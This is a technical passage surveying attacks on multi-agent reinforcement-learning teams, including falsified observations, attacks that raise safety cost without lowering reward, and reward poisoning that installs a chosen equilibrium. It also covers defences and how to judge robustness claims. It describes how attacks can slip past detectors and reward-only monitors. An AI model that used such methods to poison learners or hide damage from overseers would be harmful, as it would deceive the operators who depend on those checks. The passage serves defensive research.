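Kaplowitz and colleagues give an algorithm with a guarantee for a single victim. It splits each time step in two, so the attacker chooses a reading and then the victim chooses an action. It then applies heuristic search value iteration, a method for games in which only one side sees the state. This method keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of the game for each belief about the state. It explores the lines of play where the bounds are furthest apart, and stops when they differ by at most ε for the initial belief. The lower bound comes with a policy that earns at least that much against every feasible attack.

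The drawback is the running time, which grows roughly exponentially with the number of steps. On randomly generated games with four actions, the algorithm took about 1.5 seconds for six steps, 52 seconds for eight and 2,200 seconds for ten. The ten-step game had 3.1 million states and needed 8.6 gigabytes of memory.

The researchers also tested 12 decisions of the Atari game Freeway. With the usual starting screen, a fixed sequence of actions was optimal, so the attacker could do no harm by changing the images. They then had the game start at random from one of two similar screens and let the attacker pass one off as the other. The value was 0.857 without an attacker and 0.817 with one when both sides could use history. An approximate solution with memoryless players gave 0.759, so memory appears to recover more than half of the loss. The game took only two seconds to solve because many of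 its states were equivalent.

### What a defender can do

Shrinking the feasible set is the most valuable step. If no reading is feasible in two different states, the victims can always work out the true state, and the polynomial-time defence applies again. Some overlap is harmless, for example between states in which the same action is best.

Authentication can remove false messages between a sensor and a robot, but it doesn't help if the attacker deceives the sensor itself, for example by putting a misleading sign in front of a camera. Partial protection is still useful. If a swap in the one-parcel example succeeds only 20% of the time, following the sensor guarantees 0.8, though this figure depends on how accurate the 20% estimate is.

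Redundant sensors can deal with deception too. With three sensors, of which the attacker can falsify at most one, a majority vote always finds the correct door. In general, outvoting k false readings takes 2k + 1 sensors. With only two sensors, a disagreement shows that one reading is false, but not which one. This is still useful if the robot has a safe alternative. If waiting for a human earns 0.7, a robot that waits whenever its two sensors disagree is guaranteed 0.7 instead of 1/2. These guarantees fail if the attacker can deceive all the sensors in the same way, so identical cameras side by side may count as only one.

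When the feasible sets still overlap, the defender can restrict the victims to simple policies. Solving the meta-MDP gives a guarantee for the chosen policy but doesn't show how much better another policy might be. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark in which memoryless policies came within 20% of the optimal value in 60% of the problems. Those problems had ordinary noise, and the loss could be larger under attack.

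Another restriction requires the victims' action probabilities to change little when a reading is false. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that this limits the damage. For rewards between 0 and 1, a simple version of the argument bounds the loss by δ/(1 − γ)², where δ is the largest possible shift in the probabilities (their total variation distance). With γ = 0.9 and a shift of 1%, the victim loses at most 1 out of a possible 10. The bound is weaker for teams because the shifts can add up. If ten robots each shift by 1%, the joint action's probabilities can shift by up to 10%, which raises the bound to 10, the most the team could lose anyway.

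A defender can also accept an approximate solution. For problems small enough to solve, Kaplowitz and colleagues' algorithm guarantees a value within ε of the best, while a policy from RMA3C has no guarantee until someone computes its worst-case value. For larger problems, the defender can bound the best achievable value. The worst-case value of any policy is a lower bound, and solving the easier game in which the victims see the true state gives an upper bound. In the one-parcel example, these bounds are 1/2 and 1, and the best achievable value is 1/2, so a wide gap doesn't prove that a better defence exists.

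## Testing and training neural-network teams against false observations

Computing exact attacks and defences requires a list of states, which is rarely available for a team controlled by neural networks because its observations are usually continuous. In one simulated hunt, each agent receives 16 numbers, and rounding each number to one of ten levels would still leave 10¹⁶ possible observations. Evaluators therefore search for damaging attacks instead of computing the worst one, and defenders train their teams on those attacks.

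Any attack found this way gives only an upper bound on the team's worst-case value, so a weak search makes a fragile team look robust.

### One-step attacks

Many training methods, like RMA3C, produce a critic network alongside the policies. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the team will earn if it takes joint action a in state s and then follows its policies. An attacker can use the critic to look for a permitted false observation that makes the agents choose an action with a low estimate. The critic and the policies are differentiable, so the attacker can calculate which small changes to the observation lower the estimate fastest instead of trying every possibility. The attacker repeats this search at each time step without planning ahead.

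*SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) applies the idea to observations and actions together. The attack first falsifies the observations, then shifts the resulting actions. Because the critic may be wrong, the attack is also designed to move the actions away from those the agents would normally choose.

The researchers tested SAJA on teams of three and six agents that hunt simulated prey. SAJA could change each number in an observation by up to 0.02 and each number in an action, which ranged from −1 to 1, by up to 0.05. In 10 of 12 settings, changing both observations and actions did more damage than changing either alone. The joint attack's largest effect was a 9.9% loss of reward, when it targeted all three agents of a team that normally earned 194.7.

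This small loss is poor evidence that the teams are robust. Random noise of the same size on observations and actions caused a 9.0% loss for the same team, and the difference between the two losses is within the margin of error. In all 12 settings, random noise on the observations alone did more damage than the optimised observation attack, so the optimisation missed stronger attacks.

Guo and colleagues nevertheless argue that a one-step attack comes close to the globally optimal one. They assume that the critic's estimate is within ε_Q of the true value without an attack, for every state and every joint action. They conclude that the team's values under the two attacks differ by at most

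2ε_Q / (1 − γ)

The assumption is demanding. A critic learns from the states and actions that occur in training, and an attacker pushes the team towards others.

Even with a perfect critic, a one-step attack can be weaker than the optimal attack. Suppose the attacker alters the actions of the warehouse robots from the earlier example instead of their observations, with the same consequences as before and γ = 0.9. In the aisle, a perfect critic assigns a value of 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 to the usual action and 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the altered one. The one-step attacker therefore alters the action, and the robots get 1.8. The optimal attacker waits to alter the action until the robots reach the edge of the platform, which leaves them with 2 − 0.9 × 10 = −7. Since ε_Q = 0, the bound wrongly implies that the two values are equal.

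The mistake is in a step of the proof that replaces the team's value under attack with its value without one. The proof drops the resulting error as "higher-order", but this error grows with the damage. If D is the largest difference between the two values in any state, keeping the error gives a bound of

(2ε_Q + 2γD) / (1 − γ)

The corrected bound still implies that if the critic is perfect and the one-step attack does no damage from any state, then D = 0 and no other attack can do damage either. But if the one-step attack does some damage, the worst attack may do far more.

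Both bounds also require the critic to evaluate the agents' action in the true state, whereas SAJA's observation attack evaluates it in the false one. The attack can therefore favour a false observation that gets a low value estimate over one that causes harm. For example, if a robot in an empty hall observes a false cliff edge, the critic's estimate is very low, but the robot only steps back. This may be one reason why random noise did better.

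### Adversaries that learn to plan ahead

An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can avoid this short-sightedness, because its reward is the team's loss over the whole run. It acts in the meta-MDP and uses a neural network instead of a table.

The difficulty is the number of choices. In one StarCraft II battle, each of nine agents receives 162 numbers, so a false joint observation consists of 1,458 numbers. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AdapAM, an attack that makes the problem smaller by splitting it in two. At each time step, AdapAM first picks one agent and a harmful action for it. This battle has only 135 agent-action pairs, and AdapAM uses reinforcement learning to learn which ones hurt the team most in the long run. It then looks for a small change to the chosen agent's observation that makes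 the agent take the harmful action.

This second step would normally require access to the agent's network. AdapAM instead trains imitations of the agents on records of what they observed and did, then uses the imitations to compute the false observation. The attack succeeds if the real agents respond in the same way.

The researchers tested AdapAM in eight environments against teams trained with QMIX, a standard method for cooperative agents. The teams' win rate fell from 100% to 0% in two StarCraft II battles and two football exercises. In a battle with 27 agents it fell from 94% to 28%, although the attack falsified only one agent's observation at a time. The win rate of teams trained with ROMANCE, a defence that exposes them to a varied set of attackers, also fell to 0% in the four smaller environments, and to 29% in the battle with 27 agents. ROMANCE's attackers alter actions, so these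 teams had not trained against false observations.

AdapAM did more damage than four other attacks in six of the eight environments. In the two largest battles, adding random noise to all agents' observations did slightly more damage. The noise had an advantage in that comparison because it changed observations by up to 0.31 to 0.40, while AdapAM changed them by between 0.10 and 0.19.

AdapAM was also the hardest of the five attacks to detect, but it could often still be detected. The researchers used a detector that looks for unusual actions and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks it catches. A perfect detector scores 1. Against AdapAM, the detector scored between 0.57 and 0.71 in six environments, and below 0.4 only in the two largest battles.

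Keeping their policies secret did not protect these teams. However, even in these "black-box" attacks, the attacker needs records of observations and actions, and Chen and colleagues also allow it to control an agent's actions while it trains. An attacker with a copy of the system in a simulator could meet these conditions, but an outsider who can only interfere with a live sensor might not.

### Safety damage at normal reward

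A team can become dangerous while still earning its usual reward. Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning trains agents to maximize reward while keeping an expected safety cost, such as from collisions, below a limit. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack called MinMax that tries to raise that cost without lowering the reward.

MinMax chooses harmful actions for all the compromised agents together, because two harmful actions can do more damage combined than the sum of their separate effects. It assumes the other agents will adjust their actions to limit the damage, and picks the actions that are worst after that adjustment. It then searches for false observations, within a bound ε, that bring the compromised agents close to those actions.

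One version, MinMax-C, maximises the predicted safety cost, and another, MinMax-R, maximises the predicted reward. Safety limits often hold reward down, so an attacker who steers agents towards more reward can push them past the limits, and an operator who monitors only the reward sees nothing wrong. With six agents controlling a simulated running robot, MinMax-R raised the safety cost more than any other attack for all four training methods.

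The next table gives safety costs for a task in which six agents control simulated robot hands and the attacker compromises three of the agents, with ε = 0.06. The "action change" attack is designed to change the agents' actions as much as possible. The "predicted cost" attack maximises the critic's estimate of the safety cost, but does not account for the other agents' response.

| Training method | No attack | Random noise | Action change | Predicted cost | MinMax-C | Reward, no attack → MinMax-C |
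| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 97.6 | 122.6 | 129.8 | 526 → 538 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 21.4 | 619 → 627 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 16.2 | 20.8 | 26.3 | 633 → 635 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 39.7 | 42.2 | 46.8 | 543 → 552 |

An evaluator who tried only random noise and action changes on MAPPO-Lag would have measured a safety cost of zero and concluded that the team was safe. For MACPO and HASAC-Lag, random noise raised the cost about as much as MinMax-C did, but it also lowered the reward, which a monitor could notice. The costs vary widely between episodes, so small differences in the table mean little.

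The paper also gives an upper bound on the damage. If an attacker compromises m agents, and their observations are false for one step, the expected safety cost rises by at most

2m²εL × B, where B = c(p + γ/(1 − γ))

Here L measures how sharply an agent's action probabilities change with its observation, and B is an upper limit on how much one agent's action can change the future cost. B depends on a constant c for a single agent's influence and on p, the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step. One factor of m appears because each compromised agent's probabilities can shift, and the other because each compromised agent can affect the cost.

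The authors suggest that compromising more agents may therefore increase the damage more than making larger changes to their observations. But the square comes from the method of proof. A smaller bound follows from the same assumptions if the agents switch to their false observations one at a time. Each switch shifts one agent's probabilities by at most εL, and that agent can change the cost by at most B, so m switches add at most

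mεL × B

For three compromised agents, this is a sixth of the original bound. If the attack continues at every step, the total increase is at most mεLB/(1 − γ), with p taken at its largest value over all states. The paper's bound for a whole run has an unnecessary extra term that grows with m³ε².

The measured damage doesn't grow with the square of the number of compromised agents either. With one, two and three agents compromised, MinMax-C raised WCMASAC's cost by 6.0, 11.6 and 19.1, and MACPO's by 40.4, 60.3 and 63.7.

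A defender could use the smaller bound as a guarantee, since it covers every attack within ε. The guarantee requires a proven value of L for the trained networks. Trying many observations and recording the largest change isn't enough, because an untested observation may produce a larger one.

### Training teams to work without each other

The usual defence is to attack the team while it trains. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier defences of this kind rely too much on attacks that minimise the team's estimated value. Their method, IBAL, attacks the agents' ability to coordinate.

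At the start of each training episode, IBAL randomly divides the team into two groups. It then hides the parts of each agent's observation that carry the most information about the other group's actions. In StarCraft II, these were the numbers describing the other group's units. With a certain probability, IBAL also replaces the smaller group's actions with those that reveal least about the larger group's actions. In the two battles that the researchers examined closely, the replacement actions made units retreat.

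Lee and colleagues prove that if the attacker's method is fixed, the attacked game is equivalent to an ordinary cooperative game with different dynamics, so standard training methods can handle it. This is the meta-MDP argument with the roles reversed, and it provides no guarantee against attackers who use another method.

The researchers trained teams with QMIX on six StarCraft II maps, and compared IBAL with ordinary training and seven other defences. The table shows some of the win rates (%) on a map where three marines fight three others. Among the attacks, FGSM alters observations, while EGA and Wolfpack alter actions. Among the defences, ROMANCE trains teams against EGA, and WALL trains them against Wolfpack.

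| Training | No attack | FGSM | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 96.0 | 76.3 | 62.5 | 38.8 | 0.0 |
| Against FGSM | 94.7 | 96.3 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 1.0 |
| ROMANCE | 97.1 | 72.0 | 88.5 | 41.0 | 1.0 |
| WALL | 97.2 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 0.0 |

Each defence works well against the attack used to train it. WALL also protects against EGA, but training against FGSM does not help against EGA at all. Under the interaction-breaking attack, teams using any of the other defences won no more than about 5% of battles.

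That last result makes the other defences look worse than they are, because the test settings on this map let the attacker replace one marine's action at every step. A team of three that permanently loses control of one member faces a much harder problem than a team whose attacker can intervene only a limited number of times.

The tests with missing units are better evidence for IBAL, because the training never removed a unit. With one of eight marines disabled, an IBAL team won 88.4% of battles. A team trained with random noise instead of hidden observations won 78.1%, and one trained with FGSM changes won only 38.5%. An agent that has often had to act without seeing its teammates seems better prepared to lose one. The researchers used this type of test to choose some of IBAL's settings, which probably inflates its result a little.

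IBAL didn't reduce ordinary performance on the three-marine map. Without an attack, teams trained with IBAL won 98.6% of battles, compared with 96.0% for ordinary training, a difference within the normal variation between runs. The strength of the training attack has to suit the team, because a team has trouble learning the task if IBAL isolates too many agents at once. The researchers isolated at most four agents in the battle with eight marines, but only one in a battle with five units.

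### Whether robustness carries over

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined this question on a much larger scale, with 82,620 experiments. Their 18 tasks involve robot hands, swarms of quadrotors, traffic lights and power grids. They used three standard algorithms and varied 15 training settings one at a time. They trained the teams without disturbances, then tested them under 13 kinds of disturbance.

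Six of these disturbances affect observations, six affect actions, and one changes the environment, for example an object's mass. The observation and action disturbances are random, greedy or produced by a trained adversary, and each affects either all agents slightly or one agent more strongly. In the study, robustness is the reward a team earns during a disturbance, and resilience is the reward it earns afterwards, starting from the state the disturbance left it in.

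Teams that performed well without disturbances also tended to perform well under mild ones, but this correlation weakened as the disturbances became more damaging. Results under one kind of disturbance (observation, action or environment) were a poor guide to results under another, and correlations were significantly lower between kinds than within a kind. Robustness when one agent was disturbed was also a poor guide to robustness when all agents were, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

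The study shows that a good score in one test is weak evidence about the others. But most of these teams had ordinary training, so the correlations don't show that broad robustness is impossible. A team that trains on several kinds of attack might still acquire it. IBAL, which attacks both observations and actions, attempts this.

Choosing the best training settings for each task raised performance without disturbances by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the settings using the same measures they reported. They found stronger evidence that the settings matter when they applied them to ERNIE, a defence that penalises a policy for changing its actions when its observation changes slightly. Although they had chosen the settings on teams without this defence, performance rose by 89%, robustness by 66% and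 resilience by 83%.

Improving robustness therefore doesn't always reduce ordinary performance, at least when the original settings are poor. For example, many researchers let all agents share one network, but Li and colleagues found that this often reduced both performance and robustness. These results also cast doubt on comparisons between a carefully tuned defence and a baseline with default settings.

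### How to judge a robustness claim

1. Check that someone designed an attack for this particular defence. An adaptive attacker knows the policy and any detector, and looks for attacks that get past both. Older attacks that the defence happens to stop say little about such an attacker.

2. Check that the attack itself works. It should do more damage than random noise, and on a version of the task small enough to list, it should come close to the exact solution of the meta-MDP. A larger ε should never make the worst attack weaker, because the attacker can still use the smaller changes. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, however, the measured damage often peaked at around ε = 0.06. The search must have missed more damaging attacks at larger values.

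3. Look at the lowest score instead of the average. On the three-marine map, WALL had the best average of the defences that Lee and colleagues compared with IBAL, at 64%, but it won none of its battles under one of the attacks. An attacker who knows this will use that attack.

4. Ask how many agents the attacker can compromise, and who chooses them. The MinMax experiments picked the compromised agents at random, so their results don't show what the worst group could do. As the simulated battle with 144 agents showed, a planned choice can do far more damage than a random one.

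5. Compare rewards under attack as well as percentage losses. A policy that ignores its observations loses nothing when they are false, but it may be useless. Guo and colleagues suggest that defended teams may be more vulnerable to SAJA, partly because one lost up to 6.9% of its reward while a similar undefended team lost at most 5.4%. With all three agents under attack, though, the defended team still earned 130.7 and the undefended one 127.3. Another defended team earned less than the undefended one both with and without the attack, so its defence was no help in this test.

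6. Measure safety costs separately from reward. The MinMax results also suggest a check for use after deployment, which is to compare the safety cost that the critic predicts with the cost that occurs. An adaptive attacker could try to keep the two close together, so this check needs testing too.

7. Find out what "unseen" means. In the IBAL experiments, the unseen attacks were mostly familiar kinds with new random seeds. A stricter test uses a kind of attack that played no part in training the team or choosing its settings, such as false observations for a team that has only faced altered actions.

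## Checking whether altered rewards can install a chosen equilibrium

In offline reward poisoning, an attacker alters the rewards in a fixed record of past play before the agents learn from it, and leaves their sensors alone. The attacker has a target policy π†, which assigns every agent an action in every state, and looks for the smallest change to the rewards that makes π† the only rational choice. The size of the change is usually the sum of the absolute differences between the true and altered rewards.

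### Why the target has to be unique and strict

If an attacker only makes the target an equilibrium, the learners may settle on another one, as the corridor with two robots showed. Ties cause a similar problem. To make waiting dominant for A, the attacker had to cut A's reported reward for crossing first from 10 to below 8.1, the value of waiting. At exactly 8.1, A is indifferent and may go anyway. *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes such ties as a security flaw of many classical mechanisms, because players who only weakly prefer the intended action may do something else.

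Any cut of more than 1.9 works, but there is no smallest number greater than 1.9, so the attacker's problem has no exact solution. The usual remedy is to require the target to beat every alternative by at least a small margin ι. With ι = 0.01, the smallest cut is 1.91.

An equilibrium is strict if any player who deviated alone would do worse. A strict equilibrium need not be unique; in the original corridor, "A first" and "B first" are both strict.

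### Making the target dominant

In their 2022 work on fixed datasets, Wu and colleagues make the target a Markov perfect dominant strategy equilibrium, in which each agent's target action is dominant in every state. The attacker only has to assume that the agents never take a dominated action, so it doesn't need to know which algorithm they use.

The agents may be cautious about limited data. They estimate each reward by the average of the matching records, but treat any game within their confidence bounds as possible. Let R†ᵢ(**a**) be agent i's average reward for joint action **a** after the attack, and let ρ be the half-width of the confidence interval, which shrinks as the number of records grows. For a game with one round, the attacker's problem is to minimise the total change subject to

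R†ᵢ(π†ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − ρ ≥ R†ᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + ρ + ι

for every agent i, every action aᵢ other than the target, and every combination a₋ᵢ of the others' actions. All rewards must stay between −b and b. Even the most pessimistic estimate for the target action then exceeds the most optimistic estimate for any alternative. The constraints are linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves in polynomial time.

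With several time steps, the attacker applies the same condition to Q-values, which include future rewards. It works backwards from the last step, keeping a lower and an upper bound on each Q-value and assuming that later play follows π†. Wu and colleagues show that this is still a linear program, and that it has a solution if

ι ≤ 2b − (H + 1)ρ

for a game of H steps. The attack that proves this is crude: it reports b whenever an agent takes its target action and −b whenever it doesn't.

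More data makes the attack possible in more cases because it reduces the learners' uncertainty. With ten steps, four states, four joint actions and 95% confidence, about 980 records of every joint action in every state at every step are enough for the attack to be possible. If a joint action is missing from the data, the attacker cannot force every kind of learner into the chosen equilibrium, because some will assume rewards for that action that no alteration can rule out.

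The finite horizon is essential because a task without a last step can keep a second equilibrium. With a finite horizon, each agent has one sensible action at the last step. That fixes what happens after the second-to-last step, so each agent has one sensible action there too, and so on back to the start. In the corridor, which has no last step, suppose the attacker tells B that a collision earns 0.5 and tells A that crossing first earns 8. If later play follows the target, B does better by going and A does better by waiting, whatever the other robot does. But "A first" is still an equilibrium, because B then expects A to go again after a collision. Going is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6 to B, while waiting is worth 9. Raising the false collision reward to 1 removes this equilibrium, because going is then worth 9.1.

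### Attacking the agents together or separately

An attacker could instead apply a single-learner method to each agent in turn. Wu and colleagues show that this can waste effort. Their example is the two-player game that illustrated dominant strategies. Action 1 always earns 1 more than action 2 in that game, so an attacker who wants both players to choose action 1 has nothing to change.

Now suppose the dataset has 20 records: one in which both players chose action 1, one in which both chose action 2, and nine of each mixed combination. If we ignore the other player's action, the average reward is (3 + 9 × 1)/10 = 1.2 for action 1 and (0 + 9 × 2)/10 = 1.8 for action 2. The attacker has to change each player's rewards by a total of just over 6 to reverse that order.

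The joint attack requires smaller changes to the rewards here because learners who see each other's actions can attribute the misleading averages to the other player's choices. Agents who see only their own actions would choose action 2 from the unaltered data, so an attacker who relied on the joint analysis would fail against them.

The minimum cost of a joint attack depends on how far the target is from being dominant. For each agent and each combination of the others' actions, the gap is the amount by which the target action's reward would have to rise to satisfy the constraint above. Δ is the sum of these gaps, with a small correction for cases where the limit b restricts the reward changes. In a one-round game, the minimum cost lies between N_min × Δ and N_max × Δ, where N_min and N_max are the smallest and largest numbers of records for any joint action.

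Δ can contain a very large number of gaps. With ten robots and five actions each, every robot faces 5⁹, or about two million, combinations of the others' actions in each state. Wu and colleagues construct datasets in which the attacker has to close a gap for every combination. Poisoning a large team this way can therefore require a great many reward changes, but an attacker may not need dominance.

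### Zero-sum games

With two players and opposite rewards, a unique Nash equilibrium is enough, and *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* describes exactly when a game has one at the target. Let R(i, j) be player 1's reward when player 1 picks i and player 2 picks j. Player 2 gets −R(i, j). A pair of actions (i\*, j\*) is the unique equilibrium if and only if

R(i, j\*) < R(i\*, j\*) < R(i\*, j)

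for every other i and j. In other words, the pair has to be a strict equilibrium.

Strictness is enough because equilibria of zero-sum games are interchangeable. If player 1 had another equilibrium policy, it would earn just as much against j\* as i\* does. The left-hand inequality rules that out, and the same argument applies to player 2.

The games that satisfy these inequalities form the *unique Nash set* of the target. For a Markov game, the inequalities must hold for the Q-values in every state at every step. The attacker also needs a model of the learners, which is the set of games they might infer from the altered data. The attack succeeds if and only if this whole set lies inside the unique Nash set. If the inequalities must hold with a margin ι and a box encloses the plausible games, finding the smallest successful change to the rewards is again a linear program.

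In a small example based on rock-paper-scissors, the attacker wants both players to choose rock. The dataset has one record for each combination of moves in which at least one player chooses rock. The table shows player 1's reward.

| Player 1, player 2 | True reward | After the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rock, rock | 0 | 0 |
| Rock, paper | −1 | 0.01 |
| Rock, scissors | 1 | 1 |
| Paper, rock | 1 | −0.01 |
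| Scissors, rock | −1 | −1 |

The total change is 2.02. The learners now believe that paper loses slightly to rock, so neither player wants to switch.

This attack doesn't need data on paper against scissors, but an attack that makes rock dominant does, because rock would also have to be a better answer to paper than scissors is. With the full table, that attack would have to change the rewards by a total of just over 4 if the game remains zero-sum.

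The attacker has to change the rewards more when learners are cautious. If they allow for an error of ρ = 0.1 in every reward, the attacker has to report −0.21 for paper against rock and 0.21 for rock against paper, and the total change rises to 2.42. With ρ = 0.5 the attack becomes impossible, since it would need rewards above 1. However, learners with that much doubt wouldn't learn much from unaltered data either.

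The researchers also compared attack costs on randomly generated games of matching pennies, in which player 1 wins if both players show the same side. Their attack cost about half as much as one that made the target dominant (99 against 198 for the largest datasets). Unlike the saving in rock-paper-scissors, which is real, this advantage seems to come from how they counted. In a zero-sum attack, one altered number changes both players' rewards, while the dominance attack alters each player's reward separately. On average, changing a single table entry from −0.5 to just over 0.5 makes heads dominant for both players and costs no more than their attack.

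### Targets that randomise

An attacker may want the players to randomise, because most games have equilibria in which players do and a deterministic one could look suspicious. With cautious learners, the attacker generally can't install such an equilibrium, because even a small change in the rewards changes the equilibrium probabilities. In matching pennies with rewards of 1 and −1, both players show heads half the time. If matching heads earns 1.1, they show it 49% of the time. A set of plausible games that contains both versions therefore has no common equilibrium.

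Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, assume instead that the players receive the exact reward table. They consider two-player zero-sum games, and the attacker can also require the value v, player 1's expected reward, to lie in a chosen range. In a game with one round, the target is the unique equilibrium if and only if three conditions hold:

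1. Every action that a player's target policy uses earns exactly v against the other player's policy.
2. Every action that it doesn't use is strictly worse for that player.
3. The matrix below is invertible, where R\* is the part of the reward table that contains only the actions in use.

| | |
| --- | --- |
| R\* | −1 |
| 1 | 0 |

Here −1 stands for a column of −1s and 1 for a row of 1s. The first two conditions make the target an equilibrium. The third ensures that if a player shifts its probabilities slightly, the opponent has a reason to react.

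Only square matrices are invertible, so both players must use the same number of actions. For example, no reward table has a unique equilibrium in which player 1 mixes two actions and player 2 always picks the same one. The problem is solvable if and only if the target meets this requirement and the chosen range contains a value strictly between −b and b. In a Markov game with H steps, the target must meet the requirement in every state at every step, and the range must contain a value strictly between −Hb and Hb.

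The invertibility condition makes the optimisation hard, so Wu and colleagues first ignore it, which leaves a convex problem with linear constraints. They then add a small random multiple ε of a generalised rock-paper-scissors game whose unique equilibrium is the target and whose value is 0. This keeps the players indifferent between the actions in use and makes the matrix invertible with probability 1. The resulting increase in the objective goes to zero as the margins do.

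Their theorem needs another condition because they draw ε from a range that includes negative numbers. A negative ε makes the unused actions more attractive, and if |ε| exceeds the margin ι, a player may prefer an action outside the target. Drawing only positive numbers fixes this.

On a laptop, the method modified games with 512 actions per player in about ten seconds. One small example is a version of the finger-guessing game Morra, which is slightly unfair to player 1:

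| | One finger | Two fingers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One finger | 2 → 2.04 | −3 → −2.86 |
| Two fingers | −3 → −2.86 | 4 |

Changing the rewards by a total of about 0.33 raises the value from −1/12 to 0. Each player shows one finger with probability 7/12 both before and after the change.

The players keep using all four combinations, so these false rewards keep occurring. If the modifier has to pay for them, it pays 1/12 per round on average. With a deterministic target, these payments can be zero, because the attacker may only need to falsify the rewards for deviations, as in the corridor. A monitor that checks only the rewards of deployed agents would then detect no false rewards.

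### Strict equilibria with a shared signal

A strict Nash equilibrium can't involve randomising, because a player who mixes two actions must be indifferent between them. McMahan and colleagues show that a shared random signal allows many more strict targets. In a strict correlated equilibrium, each player receives a recommended action and would expect a lower reward from any other action. A reward table that makes a given signal strict exists if and only if any two actions recommended to the same player imply different probabilities for the other players' actions.

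This condition holds when a single coin toss decides whether A or B goes first. One robot is told to go whenever the other is told to wait, so a reward of 1 for following the signal and 0 for anything else makes both obey. If each robot tosses its own coin, A cannot infer B's recommendation from its own. "Go" would then have to be both better and worse than "wait" against the same behaviour, which is impossible.

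If a player has to decide whether to obey before seeing its recommendation, the condition is weaker and requires only that at least two of its possible recommendations imply different behaviour by the others. Neither condition is needed for a player who always receives the same recommendation. For both kinds of equilibrium, polynomial-sized linear programs find the smallest sufficient changes to the rewards.

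McMahan and colleagues argue that players' behaviour is predictable when an equilibrium is strict, but this holds only if each player believes the others will follow the recommendation. A government can publish its recommendation along with the new rules, but a secret attacker usually can't. Its victims may settle on a different strict equilibrium, so the attacker still needs the chosen equilibrium to be the only one.

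### Rewards with fixed levels

Many rewards can take only a few values, such as win, draw and loss. In *The Game Changer Problem*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) study what an attacker can do when every entry in the altered reward table must come from a finite set of values. They assume that each player has at least two actions.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the attacker needs at least three reward levels, because the other entries in the target's column must be lower than the target and those in its row must be higher. Three levels are also enough. The attacker can set the rest of the target's column to the lowest level, the rest of its row to the highest, and the target and all remaining entries to the middle level.

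In a general-sum game with any number of players, two reward levels are necessary and sufficient to make the target strictly dominant. Each player gets the higher reward for its target action and the lower one for any other action.

A zero-sum game therefore cannot have a unique deterministic equilibrium if its table contains only wins and losses. This protects a published table, but a dataset may still be vulnerable. If learners average 100 records of the same joint action, an attacker can produce almost any average by relabelling some wins as losses.

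Fixed levels also remove the need for an artificial margin, because two different levels are always a minimum distance apart. For a zero-sum game, Han and colleagues compute the cheapest change exactly by trying each level for the target's entry. Once they have chosen that level, every other entry follows:

- In the target's column, take the level nearest to the original reward, but at least one level below the target.
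- In the target's row, take the nearest level, but at least one level above the target.
- Everywhere else, take the nearest level.

The algorithm goes through the levels in order and updates the cost instead of recalculating it. With m levels and |A| joint actions, its running time for one target grows no faster than

(m + |A|) × log m

and trying every possible target multiplies this by |A|. In a general-sum game, the problem splits into a separate small problem for each player and each combination of the others' actions. The running time for n players is then

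(m + n|A|) × log m + m × Σᵢ |A₋ᵢ|

where |A₋ᵢ| is the number of combinations available to everyone except player i. Both bounds are polynomial in the size of the reward table, which itself grows exponentially with the number of players. On random zero-sum games with six actions per player and ten levels, the costs matched those from a slower integer program, and the target was the unique equilibrium every time.

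For zero-sum Markov games, they give only an integer program, not a fast algorithm. The program again needs a margin, because Q-values combine rewards with probabilities and can be closer together than the levels.

Their example is a zero-sum game with the levels −1, 0, 1 and 2. The table gives the row player's rewards.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 0 | 2 |
| Down | 0 | 0 |

"Up, left" is already an equilibrium, but the row player is indifferent between up and down. To make it the unique equilibrium, the attacker needs "down, left" < "up, left" < "up, right". The "up, left" entry therefore can't be −1, the lowest allowed value, or 2, the highest. The attacker can either keep it at 0 and lower "down, left" to −1, or raise it to 1 and leave the other entries unchanged. Both solutions change the rewards by a total of 1.

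Raising the target's own reward is easier to notice than lowering the reward for "down, left", because it changes what the players receive in every round. The players stop receiving the "down, left" reward once they follow the target.

The same calculation for all four possible targets gives the following costs. The last column drops the restriction to fixed levels.

| Target | Smallest change with four levels | Change needed if any number is allowed |
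| --- | --- | --- |
| Up, left | 1 | Anything above 0 |
| Down, left | 2 | Anything above 0 |
| Up, right | 3 | Anything above 2 |
| Down, right | 4 | Anything above 2 |

Just rejecting rewards that are not valid levels forces the attacker to make a larger change in every one of these attacks. Without that check, an attacker can install either of the first two targets with a change too small for any auditor to notice.

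### What the minimum cost tells a defender

A defender can run the same programs for each dangerous joint policy to find out how closely it has to check the rewards. If "down, right" is the only dangerous outcome in the example, checks that reliably catch a total change of 4 or more prevent an attacker from installing it. The defender has to catch a single entry that is off by one level if "up, left" is dangerous. Han and colleagues add that good checks can deter an attacker, since it does best to leave the rewards alone when every successful change would lose it more than it gained.

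The minimum has to match the solution concept. The cost of making a target dominant can be much too reassuring, because a unique Nash equilibrium may be cheaper. Take this game, with the row player's reward first:

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
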